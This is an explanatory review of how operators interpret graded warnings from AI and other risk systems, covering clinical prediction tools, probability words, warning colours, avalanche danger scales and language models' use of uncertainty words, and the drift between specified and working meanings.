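# How operators reinterpret graded AI warnings, and how drift in meaning can be detected

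## What does a graded AI warning say, and when has its meaning drifted?

A graded warning places a case in one of several ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. Nurses receive graded warnings about patients who may deteriorate, child welfare call screeners receive them about reports of child neglect, and security analysts receive them about suspicious network activity. In most of these AI systems, a model computes a number for each case and a rule converts that number into a level. The operator, who receives the warning and decides what to do about it, may see only the level.

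A red warning in one hospital system can mean something quite different from a red warning in another, and staff who use one system for a year can end up reading red differently from how its designers defined it. Meaning drift occurs when operators come to interpret a warning level in a new way and the system's documentation does not record the change. Recognising drift requires a baseline, and the obvious one is the designers' own definition of the level, though designers define levels in very different ways.

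### Rank, predictive value and score limits

Hospitals in the Austrian province of Styria use a machine-learning tool that estimates each patient's risk of delirium, an acute state of confusion, from the electronic health record. The tool is designed to mark the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk with a red icon and the next 10% with a yellow one; the rest get no icon. The developers chose those shares after considering how common delirium is and how much capacity the wards have for preventing it. In *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues (2026) evaluated the tool on 2,002 patients admitted to a trauma ward in Graz over a year. Of the 296 patients rated red on the first evening, 106 (36%) had delirium, compared with 17% of those rated yellow and just under 2% of those with no icon.

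A definition by rank contains none of those percentages. It also does not fix the share of reds on a particular ward. Red covered 14.8% of the trauma patients, about three times the nominal 5%, probably because of how the cut-offs were set. *Machine learning-based delirium prediction in surgical in-patients* (Jauk, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers used the 85th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk in a reference set of patients. A ward whose patients run at higher risk than the reference set will see more red. In the paper's test on 738 surgical patients, 34.8% landed in the two upper levels, where the percentiles would suggest 15%. A trauma nurse who took red to mark the highest-risk one in twenty would understand the definition but underestimate the share of reds on the ward.

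*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a New York hospital group's model, which colours its predictions green, orange or red. The model predicts a favourable outcome, defined as 96 hours without death, intensive care, heavy oxygen support or a return to hospital after discharge. The team set the green threshold so that 90% of green predictions would be right, and the lower threshold so that 80% of green and orange predictions combined would be right. In data held back from training, favourable outcomes followed 90.0% of green, 67.3% of orange and 7.9% of red predictions. Each colour therefore corresponds to a probability, but a reader who mistakes the 80% for the orange success rate will overestimate that rate by about 13 points.

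*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) describes a Korean intensive-care monitor whose software turns vital signs into a cardiac-arrest score from 0 to 100. The monitor puts a white border around scores up to 40, a yellow one around scores from 41 to 70, and a red one around anything higher. The designers define the colours as normal, increased risk and high risk, but attach no frequency of arrest to any of them. Nothing in the definition supports reading a score of 70 as a 70% chance of arrest, though it would be natural to read it that way.

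Some scales for overseeing AI systems leave out probability. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) sorts AI agents' failures by how much damage they do, using four levels adapted from a military safety standard. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) has a language model rate each exchange between an expert and an AI as high, medium or low risk, and "high" applies when a wrong conclusion could cause serious harm that is hard or impossible to undo. An answer can be almost certainly correct and still get "high" on that scale, so an expert who reads "high" as "probably wrong" has mistaken a rating of potential harm for a probability of error.

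### Trigger, claimed risk and requested action

A complete specification of a warning level has three parts. The trigger is the condition under which the system shows the level. The claimed risk is the designers' statement of which event may happen, over what period, and how likely or grave it is. The requested action is what they want the operator to do. The UK's National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a points system for vital signs that involves no AI, has all three. According to *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score*, the points indicate the risk of death, cardiac arrest or admission to critical care, and staff must get an urgent review from a senior clinician when the total is 7 or more.

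AI tools often leave part of a warning undefined. The Styrian tool has a precise trigger, but its risk label is verbal and isn't tied to a number. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a trial on general wards, the hospital displayed an AI risk score with no mandatory protocol, so each team had to decide for itself how to respond to a high score.

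A warning's trigger can also conflict with its claim. CONCERN is an American early-warning system that estimates risk from how nurses document their patients. According to the trial protocol by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the developers tune the system so that 2–3% of patients are red and 20–25% yellow, partly to spare staff too many alerts. The protocol describes a red patient as "actively showing signs of deterioration" and a yellow patient as one at increased risk who does not yet show such signs. A trigger tuned to a share of patients matches this claim about each patient's condition only while roughly 2–3% of patients are deteriorating, which tuning cannot ensure on every unit in every month.

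Operators differ in which part of a warning they look for. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use a points-based warning score without AI. The doctors found the scores arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a named event, while the nurses cared more about a recommendation for how to respond to each score. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this split is, but it fits the division of labour, since nurses receive the alert and pass it on while doctors decide on treatment. If a specification leaves out one part, a doctor and a nurse on the same ward may well fill it in differently. The requested action seems to matter most for results. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review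 of AI tools in medicine, found that the studies with real-world benefit all tied the output to a specific action that staff could carry out at once. However, those studies covered very different tools, and none of them tested the effect by adding an action to some warnings and not others.

### Specified meaning, observed rate and working meaning

The specified meaning of a level consists of its trigger, the claimed risk and the requested action. People also use "what red means" to refer to the observed rate or the working meaning, and mixing up the three causes much confusion. The observed rate is how often the predicted event follows a given level at a given site. The working meaning is what operators think the level means, as shown by their answers and actions.

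The observed rate depends on what one counts. The 36% for red on the Graz trauma ward includes patients whose only evidence of delirium was a diagnosis from an earlier stay, and the tool rates such patients red automatically. Without those 21 patients, the figure falls to about 31%. If one also counts anyone who scored as possibly delirious on the nurses' bedside test, it rises to 63%. The warning itself can also change the observed rate. Franceschini and colleagues point out that if a red warning prompts staff to prevent delirium and they succeed, fewer red patients will develop it and red will look less accurate. Jauk and colleagues avoided this in their surgical test by running the tool in shadow mode, logging its warnings without showing them to staff.

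The meaning of the New York colours changed as soon as the system went live. With the same thresholds, favourable outcomes now followed 93.3% of green, 72.4% of orange and 23.5% of red predictions. For red, the favourable share rose from about one in thirteen to nearly one in four. Part of this rise may reflect better outcomes generally, since the share of patients with an adverse event fell from 51.6% to 44.0%. Predictions were also counted differently. The held-back data contained one prediction per blood count, usually one a day, whereas the live system made a new prediction every half hour, so a patient who stayed red for a day could enter the live figures 48 times.

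Working meanings are harder to observe. Among these hospital studies, *Technology Acceptance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Delirium* (Jauk, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) gives the best glimpse of them, through comments collected from doctors and nurses using the Styrian tool. The tool showed percentages in its first month, but the clinicians complained that they did not know how to interpret them, and the developers switched to a bar with three risk categories. One clinician later remarked that the very-high-risk group did not have too many patients, so "it seems correct". But the developers had decided in advance that the group would be small, so its size was not a sign of accuracy.

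Operators may also bring a working meaning from equipment they used before. Oh and colleagues gave 22 intensive-care nurses 15 minutes of training on the Korean monitor, then tested them in a simulated ward. All of them could find the cardiac-arrest score, but only 73% correctly confirmed how severe an alarm was. The researchers traced the errors to the nurses' previous equipment, which marked alarm severity in red, yellow and cyan, while the new monitor used red, flashing yellow and steady yellow. This mismatch between working and specified meaning is not drift, because it was there on the first day.

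### When inaction has another cause

A nurse who sees a red warning and does nothing often still understands what red means.

The nurse may not have noticed. If nobody looks at a warning, it has no meaning in practice that could drift. In the survey by Jauk and colleagues, only 13 of 47 users said they used the delirium tool regularly, and the median use was three times a month.

Or the nurse may understand the level but reject it for this patient. The New York model could not distinguish a patient on breathing support for long-standing sleep apnoea from one in acute respiratory failure. Razavian and colleagues expected clinicians to discount the score in such cases, as they could when someone had recorded a breathing rate wrongly. A review of interview studies, *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, found that clinicians tended to reject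 early AI predictions when they saw no clinical confirmation. If the system prompts for a reason, it logs the rejection as an override, a decision not to follow the warning. Repeated overrides at one level, each for the same reason, may reflect a judgement about the level itself and not just about individual cases.

The remaining possibility is that staff lack the means to act on a warning. The Graz tool put 31.8% of the trauma ward in its two upper levels, and Franceschini and colleagues doubt that a ward could offer preventive care to so many patients. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients* describes a Korean hospital that used an AI cardiac-arrest score during a national shortage of doctors. Physicians actively treated some high-scoring patients and only observed others, and the treated patients died far more often. The researchers interpret this as a sign of good clinical judgement,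 since the doctors picked out the sickest. That is plausible, but a short-staffed hospital has to choose whom to treat anyway, and a record of "observed only" doesn't show whether the doctor thought the score was mistaken or had no time.

Reinterpretation is narrower than any of these. The operator sees the level and could act on it, but takes it to mean something other than what was specified.

### One example with 10,000 cases

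The observed rate can change on its own. In an invented example, a system rates 10,000 cases, of which 200 turn out to be events. The base rate, or the share of all rated cases that are events, is 2%.

| Level | Events | Non-events | Share that are events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Amber | 60 | 490 | about 11% |
| Green | 40 | 9,210 | about 0.4% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value of red and amber, which is the share of warnings at each level that are followed by an event. Green signals that no event is coming, and this is correct about 99.6% of the time.

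If the event then becomes half as common, with 100 events in 10,000 cases, the unchanged model still gives red to half of events and about 1% of non-events, and amber to 30% of events and 5% of non-events. Red now covers 50 events and about 101 non-events, so about 33% of red warnings are correct. Amber covers 30 events and 495 non-events, so about 6% of amber warnings are correct.

Odds show why. A red warning is 49 times as likely for an event as for a non-event (50% against roughly 1.02%), and this ratio is a property of the model. To get the odds that a red case is an event, one multiplies the ratio by the odds before any warning:

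odds after red = 49 × (events ÷ non-events)

At first that gives odds of 49 × 200/9,800 = 1, an even chance. After the change it gives 49 × 100/9,900, or about one half, which means one event for every two false alarms. The observed rate fell because the population changed. Red is still equally strong evidence of an event, and neither the model nor the operator behaved differently.

Shifts of this size occur in real systems. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports on a statistical model at an English hospital that shows amber from a score of 50 and red from 80. Red alerts were right 53% of the time in the validation period in late 2024, 60% over the next three months of live use, and 39% when the team extended the evaluation to September 2025. The base rate cannot explain the fall below 53%, because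 deterioration was more common in the extended period (2.8% of patients) than in the validation period (1.9%), which should have made red alerts right more often. Chance may have played a part, since there were only 49 deteriorations in the validation period and 86 in the first live period. The team calls the performance consistent because the model stayed well ahead of NEWS2 throughout. For someone answering the alerts, though, red had gone from being right three times in five to two times in five. Further tests would be needed to tell whether the model or the cases had changed.

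### Compliance, reliance and drift

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two ways operators respond to warnings. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance is refraining from action or checks when none appears. The idea had come up in an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of an on-off indicator. The students adjusted only partly to how valid the indicator was, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

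In the example, if staff carry out the requested action for 180 of the 200 red cases, compliance with red is 90%. If they leave 9,000 of the 9,250 green cases without extra checks, reliance on green is about 97%. Compliance and reliance are harder to apply to amber, because both terms come from alarms that are either on or off. If the requested action for amber is a repeat measurement within the hour, compliance with amber means taking that measurement. A nurse who calls the emergency team for every amber case is treating amber as red.

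*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* uses a stricter definition of compliance, taken from work on clinical reminders. People comply when a necessary action is more probable with the warning system than without it. In symbols, P(A | N, S) > P(A | N, no S), where A is the action, N means that it is necessary, and S means that the system is in use. By this standard, the 90% alone is weak evidence of compliance, since the staff might have acted on most of those patients anyway.

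Both terms describe only behaviour. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, see this as an advantage, because researchers can observe behaviour without guessing at anyone's trust. But it also limits what the terms can show about meaning, because two people can comply equally with a warning that means different things to them. A nurse who acts on every red warning may believe that nine in ten are real, or may know that half are false and that a missed event would do far more harm than a wasted visit.

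In the ward where the base rate has halved, the manual might still state that half of red cases are events. If the staff also take red to mean an even chance of an event, its meaning has not drifted, though both they and the manual are out of date. If the staff have noticed that two in three red warnings are now false alarms, and have begun to check the patient before calling for help, the meaning has drifted, and the staff are better informed than the manual. Meaning can also drift when the observed rate has not changed. For example, a run of false alarms may persuade a team that amber is safe to ignore when one amber case in nine is still an event.

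## How do words, colours and numbers shape what a level is taken to mean?

Staff already have some idea of what "high risk", a red icon or a 4 out of 5 means before a new warning system shows its first alert. They bring these ideas from ordinary language, road signs and older equipment, as the Korean intensive-care nurses did when they misjudged the severity of the new monitor's alarms. Researchers have measured these initial interpretations mostly outside AI, in studies of climate reports, drug leaflets, safety signs and avalanche bulletins. The results are relevant to AI warnings because the words and colours are often the same, but most participants were members of the public, with less training than a nurse or a security analyst.

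### Probability words

Many warning levels are probability words, or phrases such as "medium risk" that readers treat as probability words. When psychologists ask people to put a number on each word, the answers vary widely, most of all for "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Few people may mean 42%, though. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) notes that people's answers in earlier studies split between values near zero and values near 50%. Some readers seem to take "possible" to mean only that nobody can rule the event out, and others that it may well happen.

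People can also disagree about what "likely" means without noticing. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that individuals are fairly consistent in their own usage but differ a good deal from one another. One person might always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance, and another at least 75%. Two nurses who differed in this way could work together for years without finding out, because each uses the word consistently.

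Organisations that define these words don't agree either. In the official tables that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares, "likely" covers 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 60–90% at NATO, and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. "Very unlikely" means less than 10% to the IPCC, but 5–20% in the American intelligence standard that *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) examined, so of these two standards, only the American one would call a 15% chance "very unlikely".

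When an event is rare, people's reading of a risk term can be very far from its definition. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of laypeople. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. European rules for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that affect between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 people. The pooled lay estimate for "rare" was 10%, at least a hundred times too high. Operators could easily make the same error with an AI system's "low" level. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, green corresponded to one event in about 230, but a newcomer told only "low risk" might well guess one in ten.

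People also interpret the same probability word differently depending on the event it describes. Ulmer and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave a word a higher number when it referred to a common event than when it referred to a rare one. Severity also had an effect. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia when the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that listeners suspect a doctor has softened bad news out of politeness, so they adjust the probability upwards. They might do the same for a chatbot that writes in sentences, but they have less reason to suspect tact when the warning is a coloured icon.

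Cardiac arrest is rare and grave, so these effects oppose each other, and a general table of word meanings cannot predict what "medium risk of cardiac arrest" will suggest to a nurse. Training may not make interpretations consistent. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn to attach fixed numbers to fixed phrases, varied as much as other people in their interpretations once the context changed.

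### The IPCC experiments

The IPCC's reports are a good test of whether a published definition can override these habits. The panel grades its conclusions with seven phrases and prints a table that gives the probability range for each. Each phrase therefore has a specified meaning, as a warning level should, and researchers can check how readers interpret the phrases against it.

For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group saw only the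 sentences. A second could open the IPCC's table at any time. The other two groups saw a numeric range next to the phrase in each sentence. One of them got the IPCC's own ranges, and the other got narrower ranges of 5 or 10 percentage points.

When the sentence contained no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range for the phrase. A quarter of the participants took "very likely", which the panel defines as above 90%, to mean less than 70%. Adding numbers cut the share of estimates outside the range to 41%.

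| Phrase | IPCC definition | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A warning scale with those as its two lowest levels would in effect lose a level. The test sentences may explain part of the confusion, because three of the six negative ones contained a second negation (it is "unlikely" that cyclones "will not become more intense"). But readers also had trouble with the order of the phrases in general, and about 64% of participants got it wrong at least once. Half still did when the text included the numerical ranges.

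Access to the table alone had little effect. Participants who could consult it gave ranges that fully matched the IPCC's for 19% of phrases, compared with 13% for those without it. However, readers responded strongly to the width of a printed range. The span of values they considered compatible with "very likely" shrank from 23 percentage points with the IPCC's range to 11 with a narrower one.

A much larger study repeated the comparison with almost 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. In every national sample, readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official ranges. Showing the range beside the phrase, instead of only linking to the table, raised the share of estimates within the official range from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32%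 for "very unlikely". The increase was smaller for the middle phrases, from 38% to 48% for "likely" and from 37% to 43% for "unlikely". One reason the link failed is that participants clicked on it only about one time in eight, according to Wintle and colleagues.

Even so, well over half of the readers who had just seen "very likely (greater than 90%)" gave an estimate outside that range. They may have doubted the claim and reported their own belief, although the question asked what the authors meant. The IPCC's overlapping ranges are also confusing. "Likely" formally covers 66% to 100%, but a reader could reasonably assume that it stops where "very likely" begins.

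Wintle and colleagues tested the second explanation with the American intelligence standard, whose ranges do not overlap. They assigned 924 people to one of four formats: a link to a table, a box that opened when the mouse passed over the phrase, the range in brackets, or no numbers. They measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one, as a share of the total span the two ranges covered. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, where the standard gives 5–20%, shares 10 points out of a total of 19 and scores 53%. The average score was 66% with brackets and 32% with no numbers, while the link and the mouse-over box helped only slightly. Brackets therefore worked well with a scale whose ranges do not overlap, but the results cannot be compared directly with those of the climate studies, which used a different scoring method. Readers again had more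 trouble with "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than with the positive phrases. That should worry designers of warning systems, because the lowest level usually covers most cases and means that staff can leave a case alone.

The alternative is to define the words by the numbers that people already attach to them, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) propose in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They point out that organisations have rarely tested their word lists on anyone. In a trial that Budescu describes, the team derived new cut-offs from American answers and checked them against British and Australian ones. About 40% of readings matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readings still did not match, because no single set of cut-offs can suit people who interpret the same word differently.

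In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most patients preferred numbers, alone or with words. But a percentage without words doesn't show whether a risk is high for a patient on a given ward, which may be why the Austrian clinicians complained about the delirium tool's percentages. Percentages can also look more exact than they are. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners treat round numbers as approximations but take a figure such as 52% to be precise, whether or not the evidence justifies that.

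### Colours and signal words

Most people seem to rank colours in the same order of hazard. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Electrophysiological Correlates of Processing Warning Signs With Different Background Colors*, cite earlier research in which perceived hazard rose from white through yellow and orange to red. In their own experiment, 124 people rated the hazard of 12 Chinese warning signs with recoloured backgrounds on a scale from 1 to 7. Yellow signs averaged 5.9, white 5.8 and blue 5.4. Yellow scored clearly higher than blue, and white probably did too, but unlike the earlier research, the researchers report no difference between yellow and white.

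The Korean monitor puts a yellow border around increased-risk cardiac-arrest scores and a white border around normal ones. When several patients appear on one screen, nurses can compare the borders and may see from the contrast which colour means more risk, although the colours have no order by themselves. A white border around a single patient's score helps less. Yuan's participants could not compare colours because each saw signs in only one. The content of a sign also matters, because a picture of a hazard looks hazardous on any background, and all the Chinese signs showed the same hazard pictures whatever their colour.

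A colour's meaning also depends on the setting. Yuan and colleagues mention that red marks a rising share price in China and a falling one in America. They also cite a study in which red warnings suggested a greater hazard than blue ones only when the text was explicit about the danger. A red icon without text may therefore seem less urgent than its designer expects.

Safety signs carry a signal word, usually DANGER for the most serious hazards, WARNING for lesser ones and CAUTION for the mildest. In *Children's Understanding of No Diving Warning Signs*, Morrongiello, Cox and colleagues (2016) asked 120 children aged 7 to 10 to explain the three words. Children scored 1 for understanding that there was something one should not do, and 2 if they also mentioned physical injury. DANGER averaged 1.49, CAUTION 1.02 and WARNING 0.97. The children did not distinguish CAUTION from WARNING, so for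 them the scale had only two levels. Trained adults could do better, but a warning is no more serious than a caution in ordinary English, so a nurse or analyst would have to learn the difference from the sign-maker.

Some adults misjudge where "Considerable" ranks on the North American avalanche danger scale, whose levels are Low, Moderate, Considerable, High and Extreme. In *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023) gave the five words in random order to 35 people who do not normally read avalanche bulletins and asked them to rank them. Nine people got the order wrong, and seven of them misplaced "Considerable". Five thought it ranked above "High".

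### The avalanche danger scale

Avalanche services publish a danger level for each region, and skiers, climbers and snowmobilers use it to decide whether to go out. Human forecasters rather than AI set the levels, but the scale is one of the few graded warnings for which researchers have studied the readers in detail. It also raises the question of how far apart the levels are, which word lists do not.

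Specialists hold that danger rises roughly exponentially, with each level an estimated two to four times as dangerous as the one below. Morgan and colleagues ran an online survey in spring 2019 to find out whether users see it that way, and analysed 3,195 responses. Participants who used the scale marked a minimum and a maximum severity for each level on a line from 0 to 100, and the researchers used a statistical model to sort the 2,684 usable answers by shape. They report as their main result that 65% of participants saw the steps as evenly spaced, although the two evenly spaced groups in their detailed results add up to 61%. Only 7% marked steps that grew larger towards the top, while roughly three in ten put the largest steps at the bottom.

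The sliders moved in steps of 2, which made a truly exponential answer almost impossible. Someone who put Extreme at 100 and believed that danger quadruples with each level would have had to put Considerable at about 6 and Low at 0.4. Respondents could still have shown that they thought the upper steps were bigger, but few did. People with professional training did no better. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the scale's design is responsible, because its coloured blocks are all the same size and its numbers go up by one each time.

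Treating the levels as evenly spaced can make people underestimate or overestimate danger. Suppose a skier has learned that Moderate days are twice as dangerous as Low ones. With even steps, Considerable would be three times as dangerous as Low, but if danger doubles at each level, it is four times as dangerous. If danger instead rises by a factor of four at each level, even steps would lead the skier to expect Considerable to be seven times as dangerous as Low, when it is sixteen times as dangerous. A skier who starts from the top of the scale would overestimate the danger, because even steps give Considerable about half the danger of Extreme, while on a doubling scale it has a quarter. Underestimating seems more common, since people get to know the scale from the bottom. Avalanche Canada's forecasts were Low, Moderate or Considerable more than 90% of the time between 2010 and 2019, and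 Extreme 0.1% of the time.

Whether this changes what people do is less certain. People decide largely by the level at the ends of the scale, but much less so in the middle. In the survey, 91% said that they stay home at Extreme, and 62% at both High and Extreme, while about a third go out at Low primarily because of the rating. At Moderate, 43% go mainly by the rating, though most of those also check other information. At Considerable, about nine in ten belonged to groups that turn to the detailed forecast instead. These users treat Considerable as a prompt to read further, which is sensible as long as they can understand what they read. People with little training and few days in the mountains rely most on the level alone.

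Morgan and colleagues expected people who drew the scale differently to use it differently, but found no such link. The shapes may have been too similar to matter, or people may follow the advice printed with each level and pay little attention to how severe it seems. The survey also recorded what people said they do, which may not match what they actually do. Permit and parking records from Glacier National Park in British Columbia, which Morgan and colleagues cite, are better evidence of behaviour. Between 70% and 90% of local trips took place at Moderate and Considerable, and visitors treated those two levels much alike but treated High very differently. If Considerable is two to four times as dangerous as Moderate, those visitors were missing a difference that the scale is meant to convey.

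An older study suggests that the familiar word itself is part of the problem. Before the last revision of the North American scale, the polling company Ipsos Reid tested new descriptions of the levels. People who saw only the new description of Considerable chose safer terrain than people who saw the old one. When the word "Considerable" appeared with the new description, they went back to their original choices.

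Some researchers would therefore have the services drop Extreme. Considerable would then move from the middle of the scale into its upper half, and readers who assume the levels are evenly spaced would take it more seriously. Little would be lost, since forecasters hardly ever use Extreme and, in one Canadian comparison with the next day's assessments, were wrong 89% of the time when they did. In any graded warning system, people judge a level partly by its position among the others. If a hospital adds a "critical" level above red, for example, red may seem milder even though its definition hasn't changed.

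#### What forecasters mean by their own scale

In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested whether the public simply lacks the forecasters' knowledge. They asked users in Scotland and 19 of the country's 24 professional forecasters how probable it was that a person crossing a large, steep snow slope would trigger an avalanche at each level of the European scale, whose top level is "Very high".

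| Level | Users' median estimate | Forecasters' median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% |
| Moderate | 22% | 17% |
| Considerable | 50% | 50% |
| High | 70% | 74% |
| Very high | 90% | 90% |

In both groups, the answers rose in a nearly straight line from one danger level to the next. Only 4 of the 19 forecasters, and about one user in ten, gave answers in which each step was larger than the one before. Both groups also put the probabilities far too high. One estimate cited by Ebert and colleagues puts the chance of triggering an avalanche on a fresh slope at Considerable at no more than about 1%, while the median answer was 50%. The survey allowed only whole percentages, which again made it difficult to give a realistic set of answers, but that can't explain so high a median. Forecasters and users largely share a reading of the levels that differs from the official one, although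 the forecasters were judging only the chance of triggering an avalanche, and the danger level also reflects how large and how widespread avalanches may be.

The scale's descriptions also use probability words, which the forecasters did not interpret in the ordinary way. Ten of the 19 put "triggering is likely" at 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. The form of the question had some effect on the answers. Among users, 54% gave 50% or less when asked how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche, compared with fewer than one in five when asked for a percentage or a degree of certainty. Anyone who asks a site's own staff what a level means will encounter the same effect. But the forecasters also had good reason to answer low, because the official description of High includes "triggering is likely" and the real probability at that level may be around 10%.

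Ebert and colleagues see a dilemma for avalanche services. Any standard word list would call a 10% chance "unlikely", but telling a skier that an avalanche is unlikely would be irresponsible on a day when one slope in ten would release. Writing "likely" would overstate the probability. They suggest describing how easily a person can set off an avalanche, or how much greater the danger is than on a Low day.

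In medical AI, a warning level can also indicate a low probability but a high risk relative to other patients. On the Graz trauma ward, 17% of patients with a yellow icon had delirium. In the IPCC's vocabulary, a 17% chance is "unlikely", and a nurse who read that word would see little reason to act. But these patients had delirium about nine times as often as patients with no icon, which is a good reason to take preventive steps. If a label doesn't make clear whether it expresses probability or relative risk, the operator has to guess.

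#### The revision of the European scale

The European Avalanche Warning Services, which maintain the scale, are revising it, according to *Rethinking Avalanche Risk*, a March 2026 post by davidof on the ski-touring site PisteHors that links to a user survey. The post says the aim is to communicate more clearly without changing the science behind the forecasts, and that any changes will probably be gradual. It names "Moderate" as a particular problem because many people take it to mean fairly safe. Switzerland already adds a minus, an equals sign or a plus to show where within a level the danger lies. Ebert and colleagues think such sublevels could help people see the curve if forecasters can predict them reliably.

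### When a language model chooses the word

When no fixed rule sets the level, a language model can choose the wording, for example when it rates an exchange as high, medium or low risk, or writes "sepsis is possible" in a summary. The meaning of the warning then depends partly on how the model uses such words.

Petridis and colleagues compared the numbers that 19 language models and people assign to probability words. They asked each model to rate 11 words from 0 to 100, ten times each, and took the human numbers from an older synthesis of 20 studies. The models put the words in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the other words. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. It may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive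 ones, but that difference averaged only two points and was statistically weak.

If a model estimates a 51% chance of sepsis and writes "possible", a typical reader will understand 37%. When the event is harmful, this gap leaves the reader too reassured, even if the model's estimate was perfect. This assumes that models mean the same number by a word when they write it as when they read it, so Petridis and colleagues tested that too. They gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number the word stood for. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave answers within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points, which is worse than they would have done by always answering 50. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the large models but poor for some small ones, which a hospital might prefer because it can run them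 on its own computers.

These figures are for words presented without context. The human figures are several decades old, and usage may have shifted since. In a real case, severity and base rate would affect how a person reads the words, and the model has its own biases. Petridis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models assigned a higher probability to a speaker's uncertainty word when they treated the statement as true, and a lower one when they did not. This effect was much larger than the same effect in people. The output of a model that processes "pneumonia unlikely" in a doctor's note may therefore combine the doctor's judgement with the model's own estimate.

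A model's words may also not reflect any real difference in confidence. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial models and found that the models' choice of words depended heavily on the subject and the course of the conversation. More confident wording went with correct answers in some models but with more errors in others. Models of the second kind would mislead even a reader who knew exactly how much confidence each phrase was meant to convey.

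A fixed rule at least gives the same label to the same score. To test whether models do too, Petridis and colleagues gave them the same number several times. GPT-5.4 almost always answered with the same word, while Gemma 4 8B, a small open model from Google, used about three different words in five attempts. Asking for an explanation usually made each model more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models. If a hospital replaces one model with another, "possible" may immediately stand for a different probability, while staff go on reading it as before.

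## How does experience with a level change what operators take it to mean?

A nurse who has answered fifty amber warnings has seen how many of those patients were really in trouble. In experiments, this kind of experience usually influences people more than a warning's written definition, label or colour. Most of the experiments used students, who spent an hour or two at a simulated control panel or cockpit with simple, non-AI alarms. Studies of professionals are rarer, and the largest one recorded what doctors did but not why.

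### The cry-wolf effect

In a 1984 book, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have had repeated false alarms respond to the next alarm more slowly or ignore it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) review the experiments that followed in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In one of them, by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were right, but slowly when only 25% were.

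Manzey and colleagues then tested a wider range. In their experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six times a minute, a container of product reached a checkpoint, where an alarm system showed a green light if the product seemed fine and a red light if it did not. The students could rework the container or let it pass, and they had to order chemicals at the same time. The red light was right 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on which of five groups a student was in.

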